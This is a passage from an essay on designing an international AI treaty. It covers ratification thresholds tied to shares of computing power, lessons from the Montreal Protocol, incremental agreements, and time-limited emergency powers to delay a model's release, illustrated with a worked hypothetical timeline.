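A small group can usually agree on a treaty faster than a large one, and others can join later, as they did with Intelsat. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those countries had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by countries that hold two-thirds of the world's computing power. But if the United States held more than a third, it could keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify.

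Latecomers will want something in return for accepting rules they did not write. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to give developing countries an equal part in the double majority and a fund to help pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the main limits, and the treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty. We cannot separate the effect of the votes from that of the money and the trade rules, though the money probably mattered more.

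The founders could also begin with a narrow subject. Buchanan and Tullock's model suggests that people bargain less stubbornly when they trade in small steps, because each step leaves less to fight over. States might agree first on incident reports, then on notice of large training runs, and later on limits. But they might settle the easy questions and never reach the limits. The founders may also come to prefer a small membership and want to keep others out. A charter can prevent this by requiring the agency to admit any state that accepts the inspections, without a vote.

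### Emergency powers that lapse

When a decision cannot wait, one official can make it, as long as it expires soon. Being outvoted matters less to a state if the measure ends in a month, so longer measures can require more states to agree. For example, the director could delay the release of a model for 30 days. A council of 15 could extend the delay to 90 days by simple majority, and a longer delay would need a double majority in the assembly.

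In the test case, the director could wait until day 85 to see whether the United States admitted the inspectors, and then order the delay. The council would have to vote by day 115, and its extension would last until day 175. The assembly would have had almost six months from the inspectors' report to decide. The order would also have to cover new training runs, because the company could finish another run of the same size in four months.

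Near the deadline, such a power favours whoever gains from delay. If American diplomats could prevent the vote on day 115, they would not need to win it. The council should therefore vote on a fixed date, even if some members stay away. The director could also misuse the power by ordering one delay after another, so the charter should require new evidence before a second order against the same model.
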